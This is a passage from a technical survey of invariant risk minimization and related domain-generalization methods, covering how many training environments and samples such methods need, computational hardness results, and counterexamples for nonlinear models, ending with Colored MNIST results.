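2. Apply principal component analysis to these means. The means differ only because μₑ differs, so their differences lie in the subspace that the non-invariant features generate.
3. Keep the d_c directions along which the means do not vary.
4. Project all the data onto these directions and train an ordinary linear classifier.

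With d_e + 1 environments whose means are in general position, the differences between the means span the non-invariant subspace, so only the invariant features remain. Theorem 5.1 has the same count, but here that many suffice whatever the variances are. In the example where Z₁ + Z₂ misled IRM, the class means are (1, 1) and (1, 3), so ISR-Mean correctly discards Z₂. ISR-Mean also avoids IRM's difficult optimization, since principal component analysis and linear classification can both reach a global optimum.

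Their second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares covariances instead of means and needs only two environments. Within a class, the difference between the covariance matrices of two environments is

(σ₁² − σ₂²) · BBᵀ

where B now stands for the columns of S that multiply Z₂. If the variances differ, the directions in which this matrix is zero are exactly those that exclude Z₂. Two environments suffice for any d_e because the model has one variance for all the non-invariant features, so changing it reveals all of them together. If only some of their variances changed, the others would look invariant.

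*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) extends ISR-Mean to more than two classes. Each environment then provides several class means, so the number of environments needed falls to about d_e/k + 1 for k classes. The regression version needs d_e + 1 environments.

Wang and colleagues tested ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov on the classification problems of Aubin and colleagues, with five invariant and five non-invariant features. When only the means of the non-invariant features changed across environments, ISR-Mean matched the oracle once there were more than five environments, and IRM needed more environments than ISR-Mean. In a modified version where the variances changed too, ISR-Cov matched the oracle with two environments.

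They also applied ISR to real data, using it to replace the last layer of trained neural networks. The tasks were to classify birds despite misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds), hair color despite a correlation with gender (CelebA), and the relation between two sentences despite misleading negation words (MultiNLI). The table shows accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and misleading attribute on which the classifier did worst.

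| Dataset | ERM | ERM with ISR-Mean | ERM with ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

The gains are large, but the experiments don't test how many environments are needed. Each dataset has two environments, and two class means differ along a single direction, so ISR-Mean can identify only one non-invariant direction. When the networks had already been trained with GroupDRO, which targets the worst group, adding ISR changed worst-group accuracy by less than three percentage points.

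### Matching features in stages

Chen and colleagues also compare covariances within each class, but let the covariance matrix of the non-invariant features vary between environments. Each matrix is the sum of a bounded part, which an adversary may choose, and a random part.

Counting equations suggests why matching feature covariances needs fewer environments than IRM. For a representation of rank r, IRM's requirement that one final rule be optimal in every environment gives r equations per environment, while requiring the covariances to match gives on the order of r² equations. Since the representation has rd entries, matching covariances in all environments at once should take roughly d/r environments.

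Their algorithm, iterative feature matching, improves on this by splitting the environments into groups. With the first group, it finds the largest projection of the inputs whose covariance, given the label, is the same in all of the group's environments. It then repeats this step on the projected features with each subsequent group, until the number of remaining dimensions equals the number of invariant features, which the user must supply.

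A non-invariant direction may match by chance across one group of environments, but it is unlikely to match across the next, which has new random covariances. Chen and colleagues prove that each round keeps all the invariant dimensions and, with high probability, removes at least about half of the remaining non-invariant ones. The number of rounds is therefore logarithmic in d_e. They also describe the total number of environments as logarithmic, although this ignores further logarithmic factors in the size of each group.

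Under these assumptions, Chen and colleagues mention an algorithm that needs fewer environments than staged matching, only a constant number, but call it "extremely brittle" because it depends on the exact data model. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm in a later version of Chen and colleagues' paper as similar to ISR-Cov. Matching features is easier to adapt to neural networks, and methods such as CORAL, which aligns the means and covariances of features during training, already do something similar.

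The main experiment used three invariant and 32 non-invariant features, with 1,000 examples from each of 3 to 15 environments, so the number of environments was always below the IRM threshold. Iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy, and both it and CORAL needed far fewer environments than ERM or IRM. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits with an added row of misleading noise pixels, matching features at several layers of a network worked better than matching only at the last layer. It used variants of CORAL because the unsupervised matching stage of iterative feature matching would not have extracted features that predict the digit.

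### Matching feature means given the label

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) proposes MRI, a method that reverses IRM's condition by requiring the mean of the prediction given Y, rather than the mean of Y given the prediction, to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that the average product of prediction and label, E[f(X)Y], be equal across environments.

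For a linear predictor with weights v₁ on the invariant features and v₂ on the others, this means that

v₁ᵀE[Z₁Y] + v₂ᵀE[Z₂Y]

has the same value in every environment. If E[Z₁Y] is constant, the differences between environments give m − 1 linear equations in v₂. With m > d_e and the vectors E[Z₂Y] in general position, the only solution is v₂ = 0.

This result also needs d_e + 1 environments, but it does not require Gaussian noise or two classes. The constraint is linear, so every local optimum is global when the loss is convex. The constraints of IRMv1 are ellipsoids. Huh and Baidya give an example of a regression with one invariant feature, one non-invariant feature and two environments, in which the two ellipses meet at four points: the correct predictor, the null predictor and two predictors that use the non-invariant feature. One of these last two has a lower training loss than the correct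 predictor, so here too d_e + 1 environments are not enough for IRMv1.

However, MRI-v1 requires the distributions of the label and of the invariant features to stay the same across environments. The three-variable regression example violates this requirement. With s = 10 and s = 20, E[X₁Y] equals s and E[X₂Y] equals 2s, so the constraint becomes v₁ + 2v₂ = 0. Every predictor that satisfies it is uncorrelated with Y, so the best one is the null predictor. MRI-v1 therefore discards X₁, while IRM finds it.

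In one image classification task, the invariant feature was the orientation of a coarse wave pattern and the misleading feature was the orientation of a fine one. MRI-v1 reached 85–86% accuracy on the test environment, compared with 50% for ERM and 86% for an oracle trained without the misleading correlation. IRMv1 reached 52% with its usual penalty and 77% with a better method for enforcing constraints. On Colored MNIST, where color misleadingly predicts a digit's class, the better method brought IRMv1 to 66%, about the same as MRI-v1's 65%, though IRMv1 had a higher test loss. IRMv1's poor record is therefore partly due to how it was optimized. On two benchmarks of natural images, neither MRI-v1 nor IRMv1 improved much on ERM.

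### Two environments when the features are observed

The requirement of at least d_e + 1 environments comes from searching over all linear combinations of the inputs. If the invariant features are themselves observed variables, a method only has to choose a subset of the observed variables, and two environments can be enough no matter how many variables there are.

Fan and colleagues' environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS) takes this approach. It adds γ times the correlation penalty described earlier to the pooled squared error. Given unlimited data and a large enough γ, it finds the correct coefficients if the least-squares coefficients vary between environments for every subset of variables that contains a spurious one. There are finitely many subsets, so one sufficiently varied change between environments can rule out all the wrong ones. With a continuum of representations,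 each new environment only removes some dimensions from the set of wrong solutions. The theory of IRM requires at least as many environments as inputs, which Fan and colleagues call impractical. The condition for EILLS is close to the weakest possible for methods that use only means and covariances.

Two environments can still fail by coincidence. In an example from their paper, X₁ has variance ½, Y is X₁ plus noise of variance ½, and X₂ is sY plus noise of variance 1. Only s changes between environments. The regression of Y on X₂ alone has coefficient s/(s² + 1), which is the same for s and 1/s. With s = ½ and s = 2 it is 0.4 in both environments, so both {X₁} and {X₂} pass. Their average squared errors are also equal, since the error with X₂ is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, while the error with X₁ is 0.5 in both. The condition holds for every other pair of distinct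 values except s and −s. For that pair, the correlation between X₂ and the noise in Y cancels when the environments are pooled, so ERM itself is correct.

The necessary γ depends on how different the environments are. In this example, away from the exceptional case, its square root is proportional to

|s₁ + s₂| / |s₁ − s₂|

where s₁ and s₂ are the two values of s. The numerator measures how misleading X₂ is on average, and the denominator how much its relation to Y changes. In terms of cows and camels, a moderate γ is enough if the background matches the animal in 90% of one set of photographs and 60% of the other. If the rates are 90% and 89%, γ must be much larger, and the method needs more data.

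### The cost of finding an invariant subset

EILLS needs few environments but a lot of computation. Its guarantee applies to the global minimum of an objective with many local minima, and the algorithm that provably finds the global minimum takes time exponential in the number of variables. ICP also takes exponential time.

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, consider two environments with exactly known covariances and ask whether some subset of the variables has the same non-zero least-squares coefficients in both. Checking one subset takes two regressions, but the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables. They prove that even this problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

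They prove that this question is NP-hard (Theorem 2.1). The proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no values can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. It converts any such list into two covariance matrices, so that each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one invariant subset. A fast test for invariant subsets would therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

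The problem stays hard even when the condition of Fan and colleagues holds and the answer is identifiable. The proof for this case uses a randomized reduction, so a fast algorithm would solve every problem in NP with high probability. The problem also stays hard if the whole conditional distribution must match across environments, as Peters and colleagues require, or if all wrong subsets are guaranteed to vary strongly between environments. Gu and colleagues also show that it stays hard even if predictions only need to be approximately correct. In ordinary sparse regression, by contrast, the lasso can predict well without finding the right variables.

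NP-hardness describes the worst case, and extra structure, such as the single variance that ISR-Cov relies on, can make the problem easy. For observed variables, Gu and colleagues propose a compromise that adds a weighted lasso penalty to the pooled squared error. The weight on each variable reflects how much predictions that use it can vary between environments, and examining only small subsets of variables limits the computation needed to find the weights. Under additional assumptions about the structure of the variables, a large enough penalty recovers the correct coefficients. Smaller penalties give predictors between this solution and ERM, which may suit a user who expects the misleading associations to partly persist.

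## Finite data and approximate invariance

Most of the environment counts so far assume unlimited data from each environment. With finite samples, even the correct predictor doesn't satisfy an invariance condition exactly, so a method has to accept predictors that come close, and some of those are badly wrong. The calculations in this section are our own except where we credit a paper.

### A wrong predictor that almost passes

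In the original three-variable example, only s varies between environments, and a linear predictor is invariant when

s(v₁² + 2v₁v₂ + 2v₂² − v₁ − 2v₂) + v₂² = 0

With unlimited data, two values of s are enough to exclude v = (0.983, 0.1), which gives X₂ a small weight. But the bracket is very close to zero (it vanishes at v₁ = 0.983095, the value we use below), so the left-hand side is v₂² = 0.01 for every s, and adding more environments of this kind never makes the miss larger.

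The left-hand side is the mean of f(X)(f(X) − Y), where f(X) is the prediction, so we can estimate it with a sample average. The table shows how many samples it takes for the difference between the two sides to be twice the standard error of that average.

| Environment | Size of the miss | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| s = 10 | 0.01 | 3.9 million |
| s = 20 | 0.01 | 15 million |
| s = 10, with the noise variance in X₂ raised from 1 to 100 | 1 | 475 |

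As the last row shows, a strong intervention on X₂ can do more than a very large increase in data.

Without such an intervention, a method that selects the most accurate invariant predictor will choose v over X₁, because at s = 10 the squared error of v is 8.2 and that of X₁ is 10. But if an intervention sets X₂ to one million, v predicts about 100,000 whatever Y is. Its squared error is then about 10 billion, while that of X₁ is still s.

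IRMv1 has a similar problem even with unlimited data, because it penalizes violations of invariance instead of forbidding them. For small weights on X₂, the gain in accuracy is proportional to the weight, but the penalty grows only with its fourth power. With s = 10 and s = 20 and a penalty constant λ of one million, the best predictor still gives X₂ a weight of about 0.026.

A predictor can nearly satisfy one criterion and clearly violate another. The method of Fan and colleagues checks the prediction error against each feature separately. At s = 10, the covariance between the error of v and X₂ is −8.1, which would be detectable in a modest sample.

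Near-violations of faithfulness cause the same difficulty for methods that test subsets. In the earlier cancellation example, X₂ affected Y directly with coefficient 1 and through X₃ with coefficient −1. If we change the −1 to −0.99, the effects no longer cancel, and Y = 0.01X₂ + ε₃ + ε. Suppose all the noise terms have variance 1 and an intervention raises the variance of X₂ to 4. The variance of Y then rises from 2.0001 to 2.0004, and we would need about 700 million samples per environment for this difference to be twice its standard error.

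Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2023), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, cite a 2013 result by Uhler and colleagues that a large share of all linear SEMs are close to violating faithfulness. They argue that general-position conditions also become much stronger assumptions when data are finite.

### From all environments to most environments

Parulekar and colleagues avoid these assumptions by requiring invariance to hold only in most future environments. They suppose that the training and future environments are drawn at random from the same unknown distribution over interventions.

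Their main result concerns predictors that scale each of n inputs by its own multiplier φᵢ and add up the results:

f(X) = φ₁X₁ + … + φₙXₙ

A multiplier of zero drops the input. The final rule is the sum, which gives every scaled input a weight of 1. A predictor is ε-approximately invariant in an environment if the gradient of its squared error with respect to these final weights has length at most ε. The i-th entry of this gradient is

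2φᵢE[Xᵢ(f(X) − Y)]

With ε = 0, this is the exact condition that no other final weights would do better. Because the final weights are fixed in advance, we can check separately whether a predictor passes or fails in each environment.

Let δ be the share of future environments in which we are willing to let invariance fail, and η the probability of an unlucky training set. The theorem requires a number of training environments on the order of

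(n⁴ + log(1/η))/δ

Then, with probability at least 1 − η, a predictor that is ε-approximately invariant in all the training environments is also ε-approximately invariant in a new one with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof treats environments the way ordinary learning theory treats data points:

1. Each entry of the gradient is a polynomial of degree two in the multipliers, so its squared length is a polynomial of degree four.
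2. The environment determines the coefficients of this polynomial, and the predictor determines the values of its terms. Whether a predictor passes is therefore a linear inequality in the environment's coefficients.
3. Each predictor thus acts as a linear classifier that sorts environments into "pass" and "fail". These classifiers work in a space of at most (n + 1)⁴ dimensions.
4. The VC dimension of a set of classifiers is the largest number of points that they can sort in every possible way. For linear classifiers, it is one more than the dimension of the space.
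5. A standard theorem then says that a classifier that is right on enough randomly drawn points is right on most new ones. Here, being right means answering "pass".

Faithfulness and general position exclude predictors that look invariant only because of a coincidence in the training environments. This proof doesn't need to exclude them, because if two effects cancel in all of many random environments, they will probably cancel in most future environments too, and the predictor that relies on the cancellation will keep passing. The proof assumes only that the environments are drawn at random from a single distribution and that at least one predictor always passes, as the one based on the causal parents of Y does.

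However, the bound is very large. With 20 inputs and δ = 0.1, n⁴/δ is 1.6 million environments before any constant factors, while general position of degree 1 requires 40. The bound is smaller when the interventions are limited. If they only fix the values of a given set of k inputs, n⁴ becomes k⁴. If they only change the coefficients in the equations of k inputs, each with at most d direct causes, n⁴ becomes d⁴ᵏ.

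If the observed inputs are linear mixtures, the representation is a full matrix with n² entries, and n⁴ becomes n⁸. The definition of approximate invariance also becomes easier to satisfy. In the three-variable example at s = 10, the gradient for v = (0.983, 0.1) has length 2.3 when each input has its own multiplier, but only 0.02 when one row of a matrix combines the inputs first.

Parulekar and colleagues also account for finite samples within each environment. If the number of samples grows polynomially with n, a predictor that is ε-approximately invariant in the data is 2ε-approximately invariant in the underlying distribution.

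These results limit how often approximate invariance fails, but not how large the error is when it does, so none of them bounds the average or worst-case error. They also don't require the predictor to be accurate, so the null predictor satisfies them.

### The rare environment that matters

An example from the same paper shows what we give up for this guarantee. The variables form a chain in which X₁ causes X₂, X₂ causes X₃, and so on up to Xₙ, which causes Y. X₁ is always 1. In each environment, every variable from X₂ to Xₙ independently has a 50% chance of being set to 0, and otherwise equals the variable before it. We can take Y to be Xₙ plus noise.

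If any variable in the chain is set to 0, X₁ has no effect on Y, and the best coefficient on X₁ is 0. Y averages 1 only when no variable is set to 0, and the best coefficient on X₁ is then also 1. An environment has no variable set to 0 with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or about one in a million for n = 21. Unless the training set contains such an environment, X₁ appears to have an invariant relationship with Y.

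A guarantee for every environment would require on the order of 2ⁿ random draws to find the exception. The probabilistic guarantee requires far fewer because it allows failure in an environment that almost never occurs. This is reasonable if a mistake there does no more harm than a mistake elsewhere, but the guarantee offers no protection if the rare environment is the dangerous one.

The experiments used a linear SEM with seven variables and interventions on three of them. One type of intervention fixed these three variables at random values, and the other gave random weights to their causes. Parulekar and colleagues drew 3 to 20 training environments with 200,000 samples each. They counted a subset of the variables as approximately invariant if its least-squares coefficients barely differed between environments, and then checked that subset in 100 new environments.

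Most of these subsets stayed approximately invariant in a large percentage of new environments drawn from the training distribution. The percentage was lower in new environments where randomly chosen effects had their signs flipped, a change that never occurred in training. The pooled ERM solution almost never matched the best solution in a new environment. These results fit the theory and suggest that far fewer environments than the bound requires can be enough, at least in a small model.

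### How much data ERM and IRM need

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* keeps the goal of finding the invariant predictor for all environments and analyzes how many samples that takes. It studies a version of IRM that chooses the most accurate predictor among those whose average IRMv1 penalty is at most a tolerance ε. The main results assume a finite set H of candidate predictors.

In the first of two cases, known as covariate shift, the mean of Y given all the inputs is the same in every environment. ERM and IRM then approach the same predictor. To come within ν of the lowest possible error with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough for ERM to have

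(8L²/ν²) · log(2|H|/δ)

samples, where L is an upper limit on the loss. For IRM, the 2 inside the logarithm becomes a 4, and there is a second requirement, proportional to 1/ε², that does not depend on the number of candidates. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, changing the 2 to a 4 adds only 4% to the number of samples. Unless ε is very strict, the two methods therefore need similar amounts of data.

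This result is reassuring only if the mean is the same in all environments, not just in training. When only the variance of X₁ changed in the two-feature example, the training data looked like covariate shift, and both methods chose ½X₁ + ½X₂, which fails once X₂ changes.

In the second case, some inputs are effects of Y or share a hidden cause with it. ERM then remains some distance from the invariant predictor v*, however much data it has. IRM comes within √ε of v* with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², so halving this distance requires 16 times as much data.

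This result assumes a stronger version of linear general position of degree 1, in which the vectors qₑ must span the input space by a clear margin. At every predictor whose squared distance from v* is at least ε, the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of the matrices qₑqₑᵀ must be at least ¼, or more if some environments supply less data than others. This eigenvalue measures how much the vectors vary in the direction where they vary least.

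The margin matters because the IRMv1 penalty depends on the products vᵀqₑ. If the vectors qₑ vary enough in every direction, these products can't all be small unless v is small, which another assumption excludes. In the near miss above, vᵀqₑ is 0.01 at both s = 10 and s = 20, so the smallest eigenvalue is at most 0.0002, which is more than a thousand times too small.

The theorem bounds the distance to v*, the predictor with the best worst-case error, but it doesn't bound the worst-case error. A small distance from v* guarantees a small increase in error only if the inputs are bounded. The near miss is about 0.1 away from v*, but setting X₂ to one million still makes its error very large.

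The paper's experiments used four versions of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. Color usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test environment. In the version with covariate shift, neither IRM nor ERM was clearly better. In the other three, IRM had much lower test error, and ERM's error stayed high even with more data. But when a hidden cause linked color and label, IRM still did little better than random guessing. It misclassified 45% of the test images, compared with 50% for guessing and 70% for ERM.

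### Recent results on samples and environments

A total sample count doesn't indicate how to divide the data among environments. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a minimum number of samples per environment that falls as the number of environments m grows, but never below a fixed floor. For a tolerance of 0.1 and the constants in Zheng's illustration, the minimum is 921/m + 50, or about 142 samples per environment with ten environments and 59 with a hundred.

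Zheng's bound is on the average error over the test environments, relative to the best classifier for each one. It includes a term for the difference between the training and test distributions, and more training data cannot reduce that term.

The derivation of Zheng's minimum has a serious error. It starts from what it takes to learn a separate classifier in each environment, then assumes that a single classifier trained on the pooled data has an average training error no higher than that of the separate classifiers. In fact its error is at least as high, because each separate classifier minimizes the error in its own environment. Suppose the inputs have the same distribution in every environment, but the label is always 1 in half of the environments and always 0 in the other half. Each environment has a perfect classifier, but any single classifier is wrong half the time on average, however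 much data there is. Meeting Zheng's minimum therefore does not ensure that a shared classifier will work.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, avoid this problem by assuming that at least one classifier in the class has acceptable error in every environment. Their method picks the classifier with the lowest maximum error across the training environments. They bound the share of future environments in which its error exceeds a threshold τ. This guarantee is stricter than a bound on average error but weaker than a worst-case guarantee, because the error can still be arbitrarily large in a small share of environments.

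The distinction affects which method to use. In the paper's example, one classifier has an error of 0.3 in every environment, and another has an error of 0 in half of them and 0.5 in the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25, although it does no better than guessing in half of the environments.

The number of environments required depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the domain shattering dimension, D. This is the size of the largest set of environments such that, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some classifier has error below τ − α in one group and above τ in the other. After training on m environments, the share of failures is at most on the order of D/m, up to logarithmic factors. Dwork and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound for a slightly larger family of environments. D is at most on the order of the ordinary VC dimension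 times log(1/α), so any class that is learnable in a single environment is learnable in this sense too.

The margin α is essential. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, use a single threshold with no margin. They find that with two or more inputs, linear classifiers can split arbitrarily large sets of environments in every possible way, so no number of training environments is enough for a guarantee that covers every distribution of environments. They show that a finite number is enough if the inputs are Gaussian within each class, with a covariance matrix that changes only in overall scale between environments.

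Tsibulsky and colleagues build predictors that output a set of possible labels, such as several candidate diagnoses for a patient. The set should include the true label often enough, whichever label it is, in all but a small share of environments. Outputting every label would achieve this, so they also try to keep the sets small.

Neither of these guarantees requires an invariant predictor. The main reason to want one is to handle changes that the training distribution never produces, and these guarantees do not cover such changes.

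In other recent work, Patel keeps ICP's aim of finding the causal parents of Y and studies how much data that takes. Patel shows that recovery is possible if every non-invariant subset under consideration violates invariance by at least some margin. Halving the margin at least doubles the number of samples needed. In simulations with 1,000 inputs, four parents and five environments, the method recovered the exact set of parents in none of eight datasets with 250 samples and in three of eight with 2,000.

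The tests can also fail. Strong interventions make environments easier to tell apart, but they also move the inputs into different ranges, which can lead a test to detect a change in the relationship with Y where there is none. At a nominal error rate of 5%, one natural test design rejected the true parents in 49% of Patel's trials with linear relationships, and another rejected them in every such trial. The design that Patel adopted had error rates of 6% to 9%.

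A test can also miss a large violation. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example in which Y is X₁ plus noise and X₂ is X₁ plus separate noise. From the first environment to the second, the variance of X₁ rises from 1 to 4, and the variance of the noise in X₂ falls from 4 to 1. The coefficient in the regression of Y on X₂ rises from 0.2 to 0.8. But the pooled regression has coefficient 0.5, and its residuals have the same distribution in both environments. The faster of ICP's two tests compares these residuals, so it accepts {X₂} even with unlimited data. Since {X₁} also passes, ICP returns the empty set.

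Zhang and colleagues instead estimate each subset's coefficients and residual variance separately in each environment and score the subset by how much these estimates differ, which exposes the change. They prove that a method combining this score with prediction error recovers the parents from finite samples under suitable identifiability conditions. Like Patel's guarantee, theirs covers which variables the method selects, not its error in new environments.

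When each environment has too few samples for reliable estimates, *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) suggests merging similar environments. Merging makes the estimates more precise, but fewer environments usually leave more subsets that look invariant.

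## Why the linear argument does not carry over to nonlinear models

Linear models miss many relationships. If Y = X² and X is Gaussian with mean zero, X determines Y completely, but their covariance is zero, so the only invariant linear predictor without an intercept is the null predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues use this example to argue that the search for invariance is more likely to succeed with flexible models, and they designed IRM with neural networks in mind. But their transfer theorem covers only linear models.

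*Invariant Risk Minimization* suggests that the linear argument might extend to nonlinear models by again counting degrees of freedom. If each environment's constraint removed one degree of freedom from the set of possible representations, enough diverse environments would leave only the invariant predictor. But the paper does not state a "nonlinear general position" assumption or prove that one holds almost everywhere, as Theorem 10 does for the linear version, and it leaves the problem open. The calculations in this section are our own except where we credit a paper.

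### Where the count breaks down

The linear proof has finitely many unknowns, so with enough environments there are more equations than unknowns. A neural network with ten million weights has ten million unknowns, but the IRMv1 penalty gives only one equation per environment, because it measures only whether rescaling the output would reduce the error. Two environments therefore remove only two of the ten million degrees of freedom.

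The full IRM constraint is stricter because, with an unrestricted final rule, the mean of Y at each feature value must be the same in every environment. For classification, Lopez-Paz restates this as conditional independence, meaning that once the features are known, the environment does not help predict the label. A continuous feature then gives infinitely many equations, but an unrestricted representation also has infinitely many unknowns, so comparing the two counts is inconclusive. If the representation takes only a few values, there are again few equations.

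Linear functions are also rigid in a way that flexible ones are not. A linear function that equals X₁ throughout some small region of the input space equals X₁ everywhere, while a flexible function can follow different rules in different regions. In the three-variable example, consider this predictor:

f(X) = X₁ if |X₂| < 1,000, and X₂ otherwise

At s = 10 and s = 20, X₂ has standard deviations of about 4.6 and 6.4, so it practically never reaches 1,000. No realistic dataset could distinguish f from the correct predictor, and adding more values of s in this range would not help. But if an intervention sets X₂ to one million, f predicts one million.

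Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that, without prior knowledge, we have no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the range of the training inputs. They rely on a linear final rule to extend an invariance to new regions. But requiring the final rule to be linear does not exclude f, because f's final rule is "multiply by 1" everywhere and the switch happens inside Φ.

### A false invariance that is exact

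Gaussian inputs can take any value, so with unlimited data f would violate the constraint very slightly. Other nonlinear features satisfy the constraint exactly.

Take the Gaussian classification model with balanced classes and two features, both with variance 1. The invariant feature Z₁ has mean Y. The non-invariant feature Z₂ has mean Y in the first training environment and 2Y in the second. These two environments are enough to exclude every linear representation that uses Z₂. Let T be the sign of Z₂ if |Z₂| is below 3.0002 (rounded), and the opposite sign otherwise.

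| Mean of Z₂ | T agrees with the label | Error rate using Z₁ and T | Error rate using Z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y (training) | 82% | 11% | 16% |
| 2Y (training) | 82% | 11% | 16% |
| 3Y | 50% | 22% | 16% |
| 4Y | 16% | 35% | 16% |
| −Y | 18% | 34% | 16% |

In the second environment, Z₂ is more strongly linked to the label, but more of its values exceed the threshold, and the two effects cancel. T therefore passes the invariance test for any final rule, and IRM would use T because it lowers the training error. The predictor fails even when the link between Z₂ and the label only becomes stronger, as in the row for 4Y.

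A third environment with mean 3Y would rule out this T, but other features of the same kind would remain. Suppose T takes the values +1 and −1 and satisfies T(−z) = −T(z), where z is the value of Z₂. It is invariant if the mean of T·Y is the same in every training environment. This gives one linear equation per environment, while we can choose T's value at infinitely many points. For any finite number of environments in this model, the equations have a solution in which T is informative, unless Z₂ is unrelated to the label in some environment or one environment exactly reverses another. Lyapunov's convexity theorem ensures that a solution with only two values exists.

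These exceptions have measure zero, so if the representation may be any function, almost every finite set of training environments leaves a false invariance. This is the opposite of the result in Theorem 10. Any nonlinear guarantee for this model must restrict the representations or the environments.

### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

The best-known negative result for the nonlinear case is Theorem 6.1 of *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. It uses the same latent Gaussian model but allows the inputs to be any one-to-one function of the latent features, so a flexible enough Φ can recover Z₁ and Z₂. The theorem concerns a version of the penalized objective that takes the gradient with respect to the whole final rule. The simplified version of the theorem assumes that every non-invariant feature has variance 1.

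The construction relies on a property of Gaussians in many dimensions. When Z₂ has d_e independent coordinates with variance 1, most of its values lie about √d_e from the mean, so a ball around the mean with radius √(εd_e), where ε is somewhat above 1, contains nearly all of them. For each training environment, Rosenfeld and colleagues put one such ball around μₑ and another around −μₑ to cover both labels. Φ outputs Z₁ and replaces Z₂ with zeros if Z₂ is inside a ball, and outputs both unchanged otherwise. The classifier applied to Φ's output is the one that ERM would use, so the predictor equals the optimal invariant predictor inside the balls and the ERM predictor outside them.

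The share of training data outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

With d_e = 100 and ε = 2, this is about four in a million. With d_e = 1,000, it is below 10⁻⁵⁴. For m training environments, the theorem states that:

1. The penalty is at most on the order of p²(c·d_e + M), where c depends only on ε and M is the average of ‖μₑ‖².
2. The predictor equals the optimal invariant predictor on at least a share 1 − p of the training data.
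3. If the mean of Z₂ in a new environment is at least (√ε + δ)√d_e away from every μₑ and −μₑ, the predictor equals the ERM predictor on at least a share 1 − q of the new data, where q = 2m · exp(−δ²)/(δ√π).
4. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, the error rate in the new environment exceeds 0.975 − q.

The last statement requires two more assumptions. First, ERM's weights on Z₂ must be reasonably good in every training environment. Their product with μₑ must be at least (1 − γ) · 2‖μₑ‖² for some γ between 0 and 1, where 2‖μₑ‖² is the value for the environment's own best weights. Second, the new mean must have the form −Σαₑμₑ, with

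Σαₑ‖μₑ‖² ≥ (‖μ_c‖²/σ_c² + |β₀|/2 + σ_ERM)/(1 − γ)

Here β₀ is the log-odds of the two classes, and σ_ERM is the standard deviation of the ERM score within a class. Under this condition, the reversed contribution of Z₂ outweighs that of Z₁, and the average score is on the wrong side of zero by at least two standard deviations. A Gaussian score then has the wrong sign at least 97.7% of the time, and the theorem's 0.975 is this figure rounded down.

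This predictor can achieve a lower value of the penalized objective than the correct one. Following ERM on a share p of the data can reduce training error in proportion to p, while the penalty is on the order of p². For a fixed λ, the reduction can outweigh the penalty when d_e is large. Finite samples do not help, since with d_e = 100 and ε = 2 it takes at least 270,000 training examples to expect one outside the balls.

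The formula for q gives values that are far too large because the proof assigns a one-dimensional projection of the new data a variance of d_e instead of 1 and drops a factor of ½ in an exponent. The stated bound is still valid for d_e ≥ 2, but the correct calculation gives q = 2m · F(−δ√d_e), where F is the standard normal distribution function. With two training environments, d_e = 100 and δ = 1, the printed formula gives q = 0.83, which guarantees an error rate of at least about 15%. The corrected q is below 10⁻²², which raises the guaranteed error rate to 97.5%.

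With this correction, the new environment can be drawn in the same way as the training environments. If all the means come from a Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate, any two of them typically lie √(2d_e) apart. For d_e = 1,000 and ε = 1.5, that is far enough for the predictor to follow ERM on almost all data from the new environment.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM "fundamentally does not improve over ERM in this regime", but their theorem proves only that a bad predictor with an almost perfect score exists, not that training finds it. To become that predictor, a network would have to learn where the training data end and switch rules there, and almost no training examples lie where the switch would matter.

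Rosenfeld and colleagues also extend the construction beyond IRM to methods that penalize differences in error between environments. It works for these methods because such differences can arise only on the share p of the data outside the balls. ERM has the same weakness, since changing a classifier where there are no training data does not change its training error. A predictor's behavior in such regions depends on the model and the training procedure as well as the objective.

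The theorem concerns predictors that nearly satisfy the constraint. The feature T shows that exact invariance can also fail when Φ is unrestricted, but neither result proves that it must fail for a restricted class of representations.

The constructed predictor fails only if the new environment both reverses the correlation and moves Z₂ into a new region, for example with mean −3μₑ. If the new mean is instead −μₑ for one of the training environments, the correlation is reversed, but the new data fall inside an existing ball, where the predictor ignores Z₂ and works correctly.

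### Why two environments were enough for Colored MNIST

In the nonlinear experiment of Arjovsky and colleagues, the correlation between color and label reverses in the test environment, but the images are similar to those seen in training. The dataset, Colored MNIST, consists of handwritten digits in red or green. The label is 0 for digits 0–4 and 1 for digits 5–9, but a random 25% of the labels are flipped. The color matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs with small neural networks.

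| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best invariant rule (theoretical) | 75% | 75% |

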